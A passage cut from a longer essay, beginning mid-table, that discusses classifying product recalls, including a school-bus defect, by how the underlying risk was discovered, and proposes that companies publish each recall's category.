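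| The team tested it and accepted the result | The estimate of risk |

Only cases in the first two rows are evidence against a discovery method. The school-bus defect may well belong in the fourth row, since it appeared with a new release, but outsiders can't confirm this. If companies published which row each recall belongs in, even without the analysis, researchers could begin to separate conditions nobody had thought of from those someone had already recorded.
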